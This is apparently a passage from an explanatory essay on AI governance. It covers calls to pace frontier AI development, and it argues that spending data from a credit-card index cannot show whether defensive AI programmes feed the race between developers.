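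Some developers have called for slower progress in general. Anthropic wants a way for countries to verify that everyone is slowing or pausing advanced AI development, according to The Next Web. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. The evaluators are the only one of these measures that Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed a model because of safety and security concerns.

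### Why sales figures can't settle the question

Market data would have to separate spending by use to help measure whether defensive programmes feed the race. Willison (2026) describes an index based on the bills of 70,000 companies that use credit cards from Ramp, a finance company. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models in this index, while Opus 5, released on 24 July, accounted for 3.5%. The index breaks spending down by model, not by use, so it does not distinguish a hospital scanning its network from an advertising agency writing slogans if both use Opus 4.8.

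Even a breakdown by use wouldn't show what a programme caused. Anthropic announced Glasswing and Mythos Preview on the same day. If its sales rose afterwards, customers might have been responding to the defensive programme, to news of a very capable model, or to a price change or a rival's mistake that month. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time, and even if they had, a jump in the share price wouldn't have separated these causes.

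A developer could measure part of the effect by randomly choosing which eligible organisations get free credits first. If, a year later, those organisations were spending far more on its models than those still waiting, the programme would be bringing in new revenue. Outsiders would also need to know how much of that money went into training more powerful models, and whether engineers had reused the defensive work in those models. Only the developer has those records, and it has little commercial reason to publish them.
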